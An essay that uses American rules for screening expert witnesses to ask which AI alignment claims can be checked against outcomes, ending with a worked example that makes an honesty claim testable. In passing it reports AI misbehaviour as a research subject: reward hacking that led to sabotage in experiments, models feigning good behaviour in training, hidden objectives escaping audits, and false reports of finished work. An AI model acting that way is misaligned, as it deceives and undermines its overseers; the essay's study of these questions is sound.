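# Which alignment judgments can be checked against outcomes

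## How courts screen experts, and what alignment experts claim

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and the research on that problem. Companies, legislators and funders ask people in this field for opinions, some of which are much easier to check than others. If a researcher reports that a training method made a system less deceptive on a test, another laboratory could check the result within weeks. The same researcher may also estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, which nobody can check in time for the answer to be useful.

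An outsider deciding how much weight to give alignment experts' opinions is in roughly the position of a trial judge deciding whether a jury should hear a toxicologist. The judge cannot redo the toxicology but can ask questions that American courts have developed over a century: whether anyone can test the expert's method, how often it errs, whether peers have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. Judges developed these criteria in cases about lie detectors, drugs and burst tires, so they fit AI research loosely in places, but they are more informative to an outsider than the expert's title.

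### From general acceptance to reliability

Most witnesses in an American trial may report only what they saw or heard. Experts may give opinions about events they never witnessed, and jurors often lack the training to notice a bad opinion, so courts screen experts before the jury hears them.

For most of the twentieth century, US courts screened expert testimony by asking whether the science behind it was generally accepted in its field. The standard came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder case in which James Alphonso Frye had confessed and then retracted his confession. His defence wanted the jury to hear about a test that took changes in systolic blood pressure as a sign of lying. The trial judge refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. It held that a scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that physiologists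 and psychologists had not yet accepted this one. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) is a history of the case and of William Moulton Marston, the psychologist who invented the test.

The Frye test, which some states still use, asks whether an expert's method is generally accepted in its field, so a judge can apply it without knowing any science. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a National Academies guide for federal judges, describes the job as essentially counting heads. The test can exclude a sound method that is too new to have won acceptance, and it can admit a worthless one that a whole field accepts.

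Rule 702, which governs expert testimony in federal courts, took effect in 1975 as part of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Its first version let a qualified witness testify whenever specialised knowledge would "assist" the judge or jury in settling the facts. It did not mention Frye's general acceptance test, and lawyers argued for eighteen years over whether that test had survived.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* settled the argument in 1993. Two children with incompletely developed limbs had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug their mothers had taken while pregnant. In a later ruling in the same case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), the appeals judge Alex Kozinski wrote that doctors had prescribed the drug to about 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States. Every published study had concluded that Bendectin did not cause birth defects,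 but the families' experts argued that it did. Some had reanalysed other scientists' epidemiological studies (statistics of disease in human populations) and found a link that the original researchers had not reported. Others pointed to birth defects in laboratory animals, and the rest to the drug's chemical resemblance to other suspect drugs. The trial court, applying Frye, refused to hear these experts and ruled for the company without a trial.

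The Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the only test. Under Rule 702, it held, the trial judge is a "gatekeeper" who must make sure that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable, and reliable here means that the expert reached it by scientific method. The Court offered five considerations, now known as the Daubert factors:

1. whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has tested it;
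2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards and controls govern its use;
5. how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

Some later opinions count four factors, because they merge the standards with the error rate or leave them out. No factor is decisive, and the list is open. The Frye test remains as the last factor. In its notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the advisory committee that drafts the rules later put the first factor more bluntly, as whether others can challenge the theory in some objective sense or it is a subjective approach that nobody can assess.

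The side that calls the expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the method is reliable and the expert applied it reliably. Under Frye, judges could rely on scientists' opinion of a method, but now they had to examine the science themselves. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented from this part of the ruling, complained that it obliged judges to become "amateur scientists".

### What the Bendectin experts lacked

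The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to apply the new standard to the Bendectin experts. Kozinski wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion. The families' experts had impressive careers, and one had written 125 papers. But none claimed to have studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before lawyers hired them, and none had published their work on the drug in a scientific journal, though the litigation had run for over a decade. All of them said they had used methods their fields accept.

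Kozinski wrote that the court had only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability", and that this was not enough. The ruling treats research that an expert did before anyone paid for testimony as the best evidence, because the expert could not have shaped it to suit a client. Peer review is next best. Without either, experts must explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and point to an objective source, such as a published article or a professional body's policy statement, to show that at least a recognised minority of scientists work that way. One expert, Dr. Palmer, was willing to say flatly that Bendectin had caused these children's injuries, but Palmer, who had read the medical records, gave no testable account of how they ruled out other causes.

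Two of the ruling's footnotes matter for any young field. In one, Kozinski asked what a judge should make of a method that only the party's own experts have tested, and what standard determines whether an error rate is acceptable. In the other, he observed that testing and error rates are hard to apply to people who mainly reread other scientists' studies and draw different conclusions. That work involves no instrument to calibrate, and much alignment argument is similar.

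The experts also failed on what courts call "fit", the connection between the testimony and the question in dispute. Apart from Palmer, they would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" birth defects, but California law required the families to prove that it had more likely than not caused their children's defects. Limb defects occur in about one birth per thousand without the drug. If the drug multiplies that rate by *R*, then one of every *R* cases among exposed children would have happened anyway, and the drug accounts for a share of (*R* − 1)/*R*. That share exceeds one half only when *R* is greater than 2. If the drug raised the rate by half, to 1.5 per thousand, it would have caused one case in three, and any particular child's defect would more likely have had another cause. None of the statistical experts claimed that *R* was above 2.

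### The analytical gap, and experts who rely on experience

Robert Joiner, an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, spent years reaching into transformers full of fluid, some of which turned out to contain PCBs, toxic chemicals that Congress banned in 1978. He had also smoked for about eight years. When he developed lung cancer, his experts testified that the PCBs had probably contributed, and they cited studies of animals and people. In the animal studies, researchers injected massive doses of concentrated PCBs into infant mice, which then developed a different cancer from Joiner's. The first of the four studies of people found more lung cancer deaths than expected at an Italian factory, but the researchers saw no grounds for blaming exposure there. The second found an increase too small to be statistically significant. The third concerned a mineral oil and did not mention PCBs, and the subjects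 of the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

The U.S. Supreme Court, in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), held that the trial judge could exclude the testimony. The Court said that experts commonly extrapolate from data, but a judge may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". When the company attacked the mouse studies, Joiner's side defended the use of animal studies in general but never explained how the results of these studies applied to Joiner.

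Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the decision. Joiner's experts had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, and had not claimed that any one study proved their point. The trial judge had rejected the studies one at a time. Stevens asked why a court should exclude qualified experts who reach a relevant conclusion by an acceptable method. He was right that individually weak evidence can add up. But an expert who weighed the evidence carelessly can also say "I weighed everything," so an outsider needs to see some step from the evidence to the conclusion to tell careful weighing from careless.

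The Court also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion, which gives trial judges wide latitude. Stevens pointed out that the majority never said admitting Joiner's experts would have been wrong.

*Daubert* concerned scientists, but many expert witnesses are not scientists. In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the gatekeeping duty to all expert witnesses. A minivan's tire had blown out, killing one passenger and injuring others, and the family's expert, Dennis Carlson, blamed a defect. Carlson had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years. He looked for four physical signs of misuse and inferred a defect when he found fewer than two. This tire was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed some trace of all four signs, but Carlson judged each trace insignificant.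 Yet he could not tell from the tread whether the tire had travelled ten thousand miles or fifty thousand.

The U.S. Supreme Court said the question was whether this expert could reliably tell what had happened to this tire. Nobody doubted that experienced people can learn a lot by looking at tires, but nothing in the record showed that anyone else in the industry used Carlson's rule or drew such fine distinctions. Experience can support an opinion, but a judge may still ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has produced wrong answers. It may also be useful to ask whether others in the trade would accept the preparation of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. The Court warned that the fifth factor, general acceptance, does not help where the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology and necromancy as examples.

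### The rule today, and its limits

Amendments in 2000 added the substance of these three cases to Rule 702. Another amendment took effect in December 2023, because many courts had been leaving doubts about an expert's data or reasoning to the jury instead of resolving them first. The side calling an expert must now show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

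The last requirement is meant to stop experts with a sound method from claiming more than the method can support. The committee's main worry was forensic evidence. Its reporter recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that a report from the President's science advisers made the case for doing something about the "sad state" of forensic evidence. In its notes in the U.S. Code, the committee warns forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective. It also advises judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible, based where appropriate on studies of how often the method gives accurate results.

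A judge need not examine any of this unless a party objects, so a jury can hear a weak expert without any finding of reliability. This matters less in court because the other side usually has a lawyer with good reason to object, but public claims about AI have no such built-in opponent.

The criteria also determine which experts the jury hears, not which of them are right. Two experts who contradict each other may both pass, and the jury then chooses between them. The committee quotes an appeals court as saying that reliability is a lower standard than correctness, and its notes to the 2000 amendment add that excluding an expert is the exception. Passing therefore shows, at best, that an expert's method is worth hearing. Even that depends on judges applying the criteria well, and whether they do is an empirical question.

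### Seven claims about alignment

Alignment experts have started to appear in court, and one court has already ruled on testimony from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher. But most of their claims reach the public without a judge screening them. The way developers build AI models helps explain why these claims vary so much. A modern AI model is a program that runs on billions of numbers, which a training process adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs score well on whatever the developers chose to measure. The developers therefore cannot look up the model's goals in its code. If training has taught it to seek good scores rather than to do what they wanted, it may behave the same way in either case for a long time. Experts base their claims about a model's aims on tests of its behaviour, partial methods for reading its internal workings, and argument.

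These seven claims are invented, but they are typical of what people in the field assert:

1. The training-effect claim: "Our new training method cut the model's deceptive answers on this test from 20 per cent to 5 per cent."
2. The audit claim: "If this model had a hidden objective, our audit would find it."
3. The research judgment: "Of these two proposals for detecting deception, the first is the better one to fund."
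4. The dated forecast: "By the end of 2028 an AI system will complete at least half of the month-long software projects in this published test set."
5. The low-risk verdict: "The risk that this model will cause a catastrophe, as we now use it, is low."
6. The generalisation claim: "The methods that keep today's models honest will also work on models far more capable than the people overseeing them."
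7. The extinction probability: "There is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century."

One person could make all seven claims with the same credentials, but Kumho Tire is a good reason to assess each claim separately. Ten years at Michelin did not establish what had happened to one worn tire, and being able to measure deception on a test does not establish that someone can foresee how far more capable models will behave. An expert who supports the sixth claim with evidence for the first is extrapolating from one kind of system to another, as the experts in Joiner did from mice to humans, and has to explain why that step is sound. Alignment experts can also make a mistake similar to inferring "caused" from "capable of causing" if they treat an experiment showing that a model can deceive its users under some conditions as evidence of how often it will.

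### Outcome validation, track record and reputation

Outcome validation means checking an expert's judgments against what later happened, or against a fact fixed in advance, such as a fault that one team planted in a model before another team looked for it. The expert has to commit to an answer before learning the truth, and the truth has to come from somewhere other than the expert's opinion. A track record is a complete list of someone's past judgments of one kind, including misses, each scored against its outcome.

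Being right once is much weaker evidence than either. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, and that person will look gifted to anyone who doesn't know about the other 999. A single forecaster can produce the same effect by making many predictions, such as announcing every January that a breakthrough will come within the year, and reminding people only of the one that came true. Calculating an error rate therefore requires the full list of predictions. The list also has to stay within one kind of judgment, because forty correct calls about training methods don't establish how well the same person can predict when a new capability will arrive.

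Reputation is standing with others, as shown by publications, widely read posts, a senior position or the esteem of peers. It may rest on a track record, and it is often all an outsider can see, but it is not a count of correct judgments. The Daubert factors include both reputation and validation against outcomes. Testing a method against outcomes gives its error rate. Peer review and general acceptance are closer to reputation, though peer review also exposes the method to people who might find its flaws. An expert can therefore satisfy a court without any track record. The evidence Kozinski valued most, independent research and peer review, shows that other scientists would take the work seriously, and he concedes in the opinion that much published research does not hold up.

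## Whether judges apply the criteria well

Chief Justice Rehnquist complained that Daubert would turn judges into amateur scientists, a prediction that researchers could test. Some have asked judges to explain the criteria, or given them deliberately flawed studies to assess. Others have looked for changes in courts that adopted Daubert. Outside an experiment, though, researchers seldom know whether the expert was right, so they can rarely count a judge's mistakes.

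### What judges understand

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, whichever rule their state followed. But only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that some possible observation must be able to prove a scientific claim wrong. Only 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. The judges agreed little on which criteria mattered most, though they gave more weight to general acceptance.

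These figures probably exaggerate how often judges go wrong in practice, because explaining a concept to an interviewer is harder than using it with briefs from both sides. Still, a judge who cannot say what an error rate is will struggle to notice when an expert quotes a misleading one, and has to rely on the opposing lawyer to point it out.

In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff report an experiment that had right answers. Judges read a description of an expert's research. In some versions the study was sound. In others it lacked a control group, left room for the experimenters' expectations to affect the results, or contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result). The versions also differed in whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study. Seventeen per cent of the judges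 said they would admit the evidence, and neither the soundness of the study nor its publication made any difference.

The judges turned away five experts in six, and they were as strict with good research as with bad. They were more likely to admit an expert whose study they believed was valid, but they had trouble seeing the flaws. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study higher than their colleagues did and the confounded one lower, but they were no better at recognizing the problem when a study lacked a control group or when the experimenters' expectations could have influenced the results. In a real case, a lawyer might have pointed these flaws out.

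*Judges and Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 164 judges from 39 states about forensic evidence such as DNA, bite marks and shoeprints. According to a 2025 summary by CSAFE, a publicly funded centre for forensic statistics, the judges on average underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and some forensic practitioners. About 30 per cent had received more than a week of training in forensic science. Those with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported excluding more evidence. Training may have made them stricter, or sceptical judges may have sought more training. All 164 had attended programmes at the National Judicial College, so they may know more than the average judge.

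### Whether adopting Daubert changes anything

Each state chooses its own rule for admitting expert evidence, and many kept Frye instead of adopting Daubert. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, used this difference to study when defendants move lawsuits from state to federal court, a decision their lawyers make within thirty days of receiving the suit. Defendants can often do this when the plaintiff is from another state. The federal court applies the same state law on injuries but its own rules of evidence, which since 1993 have meant Daubert. A defendant in a Frye state who expects Daubert to keep out the plaintiff's experts therefore has a reason to move the case. If the Daubert criteria matter, fewer defendants should move their cases once the state adopts Daubert too, because they no longer have that reason.

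Connecticut switched to Daubert in 1997, while five nearby New York counties stayed with Frye. Defendants moved an average of 0.31 per cent of Connecticut's tort cases (lawsuits over injuries and similar wrongs) to federal court in the three years before the switch, and 0.30 per cent in the three years after it. The New York figure rose from 0.57 to 0.71 per cent. Connecticut's rate therefore fell by about 0.15 percentage points relative to New York's, which is about half of Connecticut's usual rate. A relative fall would be expected if the switch had an effect, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison uses only three yearly figures from before the switch and three from after it.

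Cheng and Yoon then analysed sixteen states from 1994 to 2000 with a regression that allowed for each state's usual rate and for nationwide ups and downs:

removal rate = state effect + year effect + δ × Daubert + error

*Daubert* equals 1 when the state followed a Daubert-type rule that year and 0 when it followed Frye, so δ is the change in the removal rate, in percentage points, associated with adopting Daubert. The estimate was practically zero, at −0.005. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from −0.18 to 0.17. Defendants in Frye states removed about 0.78 per cent of cases on average, so the study could have missed a rise or fall in removals of a fifth. The estimate also depends on the five states that switched during those years, because the effect of changing rules can't be observed in a state that kept the same one throughout.

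Even a precise estimate of zero difference would show only that defence lawyers expected the two rules to produce similar results. Cheng and Yoon's explanation is that judges everywhere, including those in Frye states, learned about bad science from the 1993 ruling, so a state that formally adopted Daubert later had little left to gain. If they are right, the ruling had a large effect that comparing Frye states with Daubert states cannot show.

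In *Does Anyone Get Stopped at the Gate?*, Helland and Klick (2009) examined a large set of state court cases. They found very little sign that adopting Daubert changed the observable characteristics of the experts whom lawyers retained, even in lawsuits over defective products, where complaints about junk science were loudest. They concluded that adoption had not made expert testimony in state courts more rigorous. But Daubert directs judges to an expert's method, and experts with excellent careers, like those in the Bendectin cases, can still use poor methods. Methods could therefore have improved or deteriorated without any change in the characteristics the study measured.

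Federal courts, which Daubert bound immediately, changed more visibly. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compares surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998. The share of cases in which judges reported limiting or excluding expert evidence rose from 25 to 41 per cent. However, their most common reasons in 1998 were traditional ones, such as irrelevant testimony or an unqualified witness.

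Lawyers changed their behaviour too. Civil plaintiffs in South Carolina's federal court retained an average of 3.2 experts per case in a sample of 91 cases from 1991 and 1992, and 2.1 in a sample of 100 from 2005 and 2006. Pretrial challenges to plaintiffs' experts rose from 7 to 28, while challenges to defence experts rose only from 3 to 4. In the earlier cases, lawyers mostly objected to procedural failings, such as not naming an expert in time. In the later cases, 25 of the 32 challenges attacked the substance of the testimony. Fourteen cited falsifiability and one cited the error rate.

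Judges ruled on just five of those 32 challenges, because the parties settled the other cases first, and only one of the five rulings concerned the Daubert criteria. A study of the rulings alone would therefore miss most of the challenges. Daubert may not explain the whole shift, because federal courts changed other procedures over the same years and these figures include no comparison district.

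Null results about screening are hard to interpret because the exclusion rate depends on which experts lawyers offer as well as on how well judges screen them. Suppose lawyers offer 100 experts, 40 of them unsound, and judges exclude three quarters of the unsound ones and none of the sound ones. Judges exclude 30 experts, and juries hear 10 unsound ones. Lawyers then learn what fails and stop hiring 32 of the 40. Now they offer 68 experts, 8 of them unsound, and equally accurate judges exclude 6. The exclusion rate has fallen from 30 to 9 per cent, which could look like laxer judging, but the number of unsound experts reaching juries has fallen from 10 to 2. The same drop in exclusions would appear if unsound experts had only learned to describe their work in the vocabulary of Daubert. Researchers would have to assess the testimony itself to tell which had happened.

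Defenders of Daubert believe that it deters unreliable experts. The law professor David Bernstein argues in *The Unfinished Daubert Revolution* that screening has brought a significant decline in "quackspertise", though he concedes that many state courts still use more lenient rules. The fall in the number of plaintiffs' experts in South Carolina fits that view, but it does not show that the missing experts were the bad ones. Some may have been sound experts whom plaintiffs could no longer afford to defend against challenges.

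### What judges write in their rulings

Judges look more capable in their written opinions than in surveys. Meixner and Diamond (2014), in *The Hidden Daubert Factor*, examined 208 federal trial court cases and counted the words that judges devoted to each Daubert factor. Earlier researchers had found that judges used the error rate less than other factors. Meixner and Diamond defined error more broadly, to include any direct assessment of whether a method gives valid results, even if the judge mentioned no number. Under this definition, judges discussed error more often and at greater length than any other factor, and their analysis of it predicted whether they admitted the evidence.

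This is a serious challenge to the survey by Gatowski and colleagues, because a judge who cannot define an error rate may still ask good questions about how an expert could have gone wrong, especially after reading the other side's objections. It also counts against the earlier studies that Cheng and Yoon review, which suggest that judges in Daubert courts mostly carry out a Frye analysis under another name. But the broad definition covers so much criticism of an expert's method that its lead over the other factors is less surprising than it sounds. And word counts measure effort rather than accuracy. The judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment also cared about validity but could not tell the sound study from the flawed ones.

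Other critics think that judges understand the criteria well enough but sometimes choose not to apply them. Bernstein's *The Daubert Counterrevolution* describes a pattern in which the Supreme Court tightened the rules, some lower courts resisted, and the Court had to clarify their duties again. In his account, the 2000 amendment to Rule 702 removed loopholes that reluctant judges had exploited, but some of them kept evading the rule. *Defending Daubert* (2015) proposed a further amendment. The December 2023 amendment directly addresses lax application and should help with judges who were leaving juries to decide whether the criteria were met. It helps less when a judge applies the criteria conscientiously but misses a confound.

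### Whose experts judges exclude

Critics also say that judges are harder on experts for injured people who sue companies than on experts for prosecutors. *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (Groscup et al., 2002) analysed 693 criminal appeal decisions from before and after Daubert and found no significant change in how often courts admitted expert evidence. In federal civil cases, judges' own reports suggest that exclusions rose. In a set of 287 federal civil appeals that cited Daubert, defendants brought about 90 per cent of the challenges to experts. About two thirds of the defendants' challenges succeeded, compared with roughly half of the challenges to defence experts.

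The pattern has several possible explanations, some of which would not reflect badly on judges. Civil plaintiffs may have offered weaker science. Companies can pay lawyers and rival experts to challenge the other side's evidence, but many criminal defendants cannot, so weak prosecution experts may go unchallenged. Judges may also be less sympathetic to civil plaintiffs and criminal defendants than to their opponents. Counting exclusions cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

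Antitrust cases show how such counts can mislead. Edoardo Peruzzi collected 286 Daubert challenges to economists in these cases between 1993 and 2021, of which 203 (71 per cent) were to plaintiffs' economists. Judges excluded all or part of the testimony in 34 per cent of those 203 challenges, against 41 per cent of the 83 challenges to defendants' economists. With numbers this small, chance alone could easily produce that gap. Peruzzi suggests that plaintiffs may challenge only when the flaw is obvious, while defendants, who can end a case by removing one economist, challenge more freely. Success rates depend on which experts the lawyers choose to challenge, so they cannot alone show which side the judges favour. Judges can appoint a neutral expert to help them, but they did so in only two of the 286 challenges.

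A better test holds the expert constant and varies the judge. In *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts*, Eric Helland compared rulings on plaintiffs' experts who appeared in several lawsuits. Judges' political ideology played an important part in the rulings, even after he allowed for differences in the law. *The Effects of Ideology on Federal Trial Judges' Decisions* reports that ideology predicted rulings in injury cases between 1983 and 2003, and finds no evidence that judges ruled differently when they might be reversed on appeal. Among 811 federal rulings from 2015 to 2018, governments and large companies facing weaker opponents tended to do better before the most conservative judges and worse before the most liberal ones. If an expert using the same method passes one judge and fails another because of the judges' politics, at least one judge has misapplied the criteria.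 People who already think AI is an emergency, or that the danger is hype, are likely to be influenced by those views in a similar way when they assess alignment experts.

### Three ways screening fails

Anyone who screens alignment experts can make the same mistakes as the courts. They can use a bad criterion, misunderstand a good one, or accept credentials instead of applying any criteria.

Arson investigation shows how a bad criterion can mislead a judge. For decades, investigators relied on nearly two dozen physical signs that a fire was deliberate, until empirical tests showed that the signs could not distinguish set fires from accidental ones (Saks 2023). A judge who asked whether fire investigators accepted these signs would have been told, correctly, that they did. Alignment researchers could likewise come to trust a test that does not separate honest models from deceptive ones, and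 an outsider who relied on their agreement would trust it too. Scholars also dispute the Daubert criteria themselves. The philosopher Susan Haack argues that the Supreme Court misused Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability, and Cheng has since proposed that courts defer to the consensus of the relevant experts. More careful judging cannot make up for a bad criterion, so somebody has to check the methods that pass it against the truth, as researchers eventually did for the arson signs.

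A sound criterion can still mislead a person who misunderstands it. Suppose a funder asks an auditing team for its error rate, and the team replies that it caught 95 per cent of the faults that colleagues had planted in test models. The funder may wrongly conclude that a model that passes the audit has a 5 per cent chance of hiding a fault. That chance also depends on how common such faults are among the models the team examines. Training helps with some mistakes of this kind, but the scientifically trained judges in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment did no better than other judges with two of the three flaws. A funder can also hire an opponent with a motive to find the mistake, which may help more than training.

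Some screeners accept an expert's credentials instead of applying the criteria, so they never reach these difficulties. Coscia (2020) argues in *Trust Me I'm a Doctor* that expert witnesses in American medical malpractice cases get a "free pass" from Daubert. Legislators can make the same mistake when a well-known AI researcher gives them a probability of human extinction, if they ask about the researcher's career and then about policy, but never about how the researcher arrived at the number. This failure is the easiest of the three to prevent, because noticing that nobody has asked about the method takes no scientific knowledge. Legislators and funders have no equivalent of Rule 702, so they have to adopt one themselves.

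## Testability: what would show an alignment claim false

Legislators and funders who want a rule for screening alignment claims can start with the first Daubert factor, testing, and ask what observation would show a claim to be false.

A claim is testable if somebody can name in advance an observation that would be much less likely if the claim were true than if it were false, and can then check for it. The observation doesn't have to be impossible under the claim, because many alignment claims are about rates. A model that deceives users 5 per cent of the time could deceive them in ten answers out of twenty, but this is extremely unlikely. "Our method gives models better values" is not testable until someone explains what a model with worse values would do differently. "Our method will still work when AI systems run most of the economy" is clearer, but nobody can check it yet.

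Some tests provide much stronger evidence than others. Suppose an outsider thinks a training method has a 50 per cent chance of working, and a method that works would pass a test 90 per cent of the time. If a useless method would pass 80 per cent of the time, a pass raises the outsider's confidence only from 50 to 53 per cent (0.9 divided by 0.9 + 0.8). If a useless method would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises it to 90 per cent.

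The Daubert factor combines two questions, whether anyone could test a method and whether anyone has. Soon after the ruling, in *United States v. Bonds*, defendants offered evidence that the FBI laboratory's DNA identifications were unreliable. The court reasoned that by doing so they had conceded the FBI's methods could be tested, and it admitted the identifications. A testable method can still fail its tests, so an outsider has to ask for the results too.

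In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned reward hacking, or getting a high score in training through a shortcut the developers did not intend, went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. The claim was testable, but the experiment had used the company's own training environments. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated it with openly available models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Reward hacking appeared consistently, but the wider misbehaviour was severe on some tests and inconsistent across them. This does not refute the original result, because the models and tasks were different, but it does make it risky to assume that reward hacking generally leads to sabotage.

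### Haack's objection to Daubert

Karl Popper, the philosopher whom the Supreme Court cited for this factor, started from the observation that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. He concluded that scientists make bold guesses and try to refute them, and that surviving these attempts does not make a theory true, probable or reliable. He wrote that a theory's record "says nothing whatever about future performance".

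Haack (2010), in *Federal Philosophy of Science*, calls it "downright bizarre" to use Popper to decide which testimony is reliable, because if Popper was right, no test could help a judge decide that. The Court also cited Carl Hempel, who believed that evidence can support a theory as well as refute it, apparently without noticing that the two philosophers disagreed. Haack traces the confusion to briefs and a law review article that presented Popper as believing that a theory gains credit by surviving tests.

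Haack is right about Popper, but the criterion can be kept in a form he would have rejected. She thinks the courts' misreading of Popper is closer to the truth than his philosophy. On her account, success under rigorous testing is a sign of reliability, and a lack of testing suggests the investigation was less thorough or less honest than it should have been. The right kind of test depends on the claim. The definition above follows this version, since it counts a passed test in a claim's favour. Haack would still object to the percentages, because she holds that the strength of evidence does not obey the mathematics of probability.

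Popper conceded that a theory yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so its defenders can blame those assumptions when a prediction fails. If a lie detector for AI models fails on a new model, its inventor can reply that the model was too small or the lies were too artificial. Either excuse may be true, but if the inventor can always find one, no result could show that the detector doesn't work.

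### When the answer arrives

A testable claim is of little use to a decision-maker if the result comes too late. We learn whether the training-effect claim holds as soon as another laboratory repeats the measurement. The same is true of the audit claim if it concerns planted faults. But when nobody knows a model's real objectives, an auditor who missed a hidden one may learn of it only when the model acts on it.

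Other answers take months or years. The dated forecast resolves at the end of 2028. Checking the research judgment requires someone to carry out both proposals, so a funder who pays for only one will never see how the other would have turned out.

The low-risk verdict is harder to test, because the clearest evidence against it would be the catastrophe itself, and a year without one is only weak evidence for it. Estimates of the extinction probability may never be checked, because extinction would leave nobody to check them, and surviving the century is the likelier outcome whether the risk is 10 per cent or 1 per cent.

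### Metrics, normal science and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts this work another way, by how people can evaluate it. For some research, such as work to lower a model's rate of reward hacking or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the main question is whether a number improved. Researchers need only measure the rate before and after, although the measure may be a poor one.

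Carlsmith calls the next domain normal science, which includes biology and physics. Researchers in these fields also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and which explanation fits the data, but they can settle many disagreements with another experiment. Much alignment research works the same way. Carlsmith's examples include experiments in which models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. He thinks alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists, because they can look inside their models and run experiments at the speed of a computer.

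The remaining category is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's standard cases are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. In alignment, it includes overall strategies, descriptions of how AI might become dangerous, and plans that nobody can try out yet. Carlsmith defines the category by how others can check the work, not by how much thinking went into it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast about the distant future is conceptual in this sense even though it has a correct answer, because nobody can see that answer when they need to judge the forecast.

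Carlsmith trusts evaluation less here because people have a weaker record at it. Scientists have often reached agreement and moved on, while disagreements in philosophy and politics last for generations. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree on the answers, so a paper's reception is a better guide to its author's skill than to whether its claims are true. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, describes the same difficulty in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The best available measure of conceptual progress was whether other researchers thought there had been any, and they largely disagreed.

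Mathematical proof needs no experiment, but Carlsmith groups it with normal science because people are good at checking it. A correct proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions may not describe a real AI system. If someone proved that any agent meeting a certain definition of honesty will never mislead its user, mathematicians could check the proof. Experiments would still be needed to test whether a trained model meets the definition, and whether the definition captures what people mean by honesty is a conceptual question.

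A single expert opinion can combine empirical and conceptual judgments. A low-risk verdict may rest on measured failure rates and experiments with the company's monitoring system, but Carlsmith notes that combining this evidence into an overall judgment of risk is partly conceptual work. An outsider can therefore accept the measurements and still doubt the verdict. Claims can also become testable as models improve. Researchers discussed whether models might feign good behaviour during training long before they had models capable enough to test it on.

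### Rewriting a vague claim until it can fail

Suppose a company announces that its new training method "makes models more honest". A single lie would not refute this, since the company never said its models always tell the truth. To make the claim testable, the company has to specify a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge.

The measure could be how often a model falsely reports that it has finished a job. An outside laboratory writes 1,000 coding tasks that no program can complete, because each depends on a file that does not exist. Any report of success on these tasks is false, whatever the model believed. The laboratory keeps the tasks secret so that the company can't train on them.

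The company predicts that the model will make false reports on at most 10 per cent of the tasks, and that an otherwise identical model trained without the method will do so on at least 20 per cent. The number of tasks also matters. With only 20 tasks, a model whose true rate was 15 per cent would meet the 10 per cent limit by chance about 40 per cent of the time, compared with less than once in 100,000 attempts on the full set.

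The company then names a date, say 30 June 2027, and agrees to stop making the claim if nobody has run the test by then. The outside laboratory decides the result. Its graders do not know which model wrote each report, and they follow a written rule for ambiguous reports, such as "the code should now work". The company also accepts before the test starts that the tasks are fair, which rules out the excuses that Popper's critics worried about.

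One flaw remains. A model that always reported failure would get a perfect score, so the laboratory has to mix in tasks that the model can complete and require it to report success on nearly all of those it does complete. The finished claim reads:

> By 30 June 2027, a model trained with our method will falsely report success on at most 10 per cent of 1,000 impossible coding tasks, while the same model without the method will do so on at least 20 per cent. The model trained with our method will also correctly report at least 95 per cent of its real successes. All tasks will be secret, and an outside laboratory will write and grade them.

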